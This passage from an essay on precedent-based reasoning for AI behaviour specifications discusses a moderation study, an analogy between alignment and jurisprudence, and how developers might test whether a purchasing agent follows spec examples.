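These are large gains, but the comparison favors precedents because the past cases came from the same data as the correct answers. They therefore showed how each community really decided, including habits that its guidelines leave out. The experiment is good evidence that past decisions help reproduce a community's decisions, but it doesn't test whether those decisions were fair or followed the community's own rules.

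The precedents helped mainly when they determined the result. Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own final decisions after they had marked the precedents. These were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, except in the AmItheAsshole group, where they were 20 points more accurate. In the other four groups, people seem to have been better at recognizing relevant cases than at drawing a conclusion from them.

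Chen and Zhang call precedents "binding" when they determine the result, but their sense of the word is weaker than Horty's, because a participant who wanted to remove a comment could mark only cases where moderators had removed one. In Horty's models, a precedent applies because of its factors, whether or not the decision maker wants to follow it.

Retrieval by similar text can also miss a difference that determines whether an example applies. The descriptions of two phone cases from the same new seller may be almost identical except that one is refundable, and Example 1 applies only to the refundable one. The marking step has to identify that difference. Chen and Zhang found that no single number of retrieved cases was best for every group, but accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three.

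They suggest that AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators are lenient and tend to leave ambiguous comments up. If so, much of the community's practice is a default, which a guideline could state about as well as a set of precedents.

### Whether a trained model complies

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) argues that judges and AI models face the same basic problem of deciding new cases from past patterns. Caputo compares training data to precedent, and a model's answer to a court's holding. On this view, legal theory can help developers decide how to combine rules and cases, as when Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Claude's 2023 constitution. Caputo also asks what should happen in open cases, where precedent supports several results equally. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy, and developers try to instill values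 such as helpfulness and fairness.

The comparison is useful for deciding what to write down, but training only makes some answers more likely, without ruling any out the way precedents do. Caputo also notes that developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers. The agent might therefore buy an item on Monday and ask about an identical one on Tuesday. In an open situation, the examples permit both. But if the developers later used the agent's own decisions as precedents, the two decisions would contradict each other.

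OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the document, may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The purchasing examples show how easily this could happen. The purchase in Example 1 is small and refundable, and the one in Example 2 is neither. One agent might learn to proceed when a purchase is refundable and another when it is small, and both would handle the two examples correctly. Given an expensive but refundable purchase with the other facts of Example 1, the second agent would ask, although the stated reason forces it to proceed.

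The models of constraint can help developers find such failures, because every forced situation is a test with a known answer. With the original reasons, Examples 1 and 2 provide 24 tests. If the agent's policy were monotone, two would be enough. Developers would check that the agent proceeds when refundability is the only factor in favor, the seller is new, and the item is different, and that it asks when the only factors are general approval and a new seller. Each of the other 22 situations supports the same answer at least as strongly as one of these two.

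But training doesn't guarantee a monotone policy, so the developers would have to run all 24 tests, each in several wordings. With 26 factors, a single example can force the answer in millions of situations, so they could test only a sample. OpenAI's evaluation suite likewise uses a small number of representative examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible.

When the agent fails one of these tests, the developers still have to find out why. Suppose the agent asks about a purchase that the seller will take back only for store credit. It may have ignored Example 1, or it may have decided that store credit doesn't make a purchase refundable.
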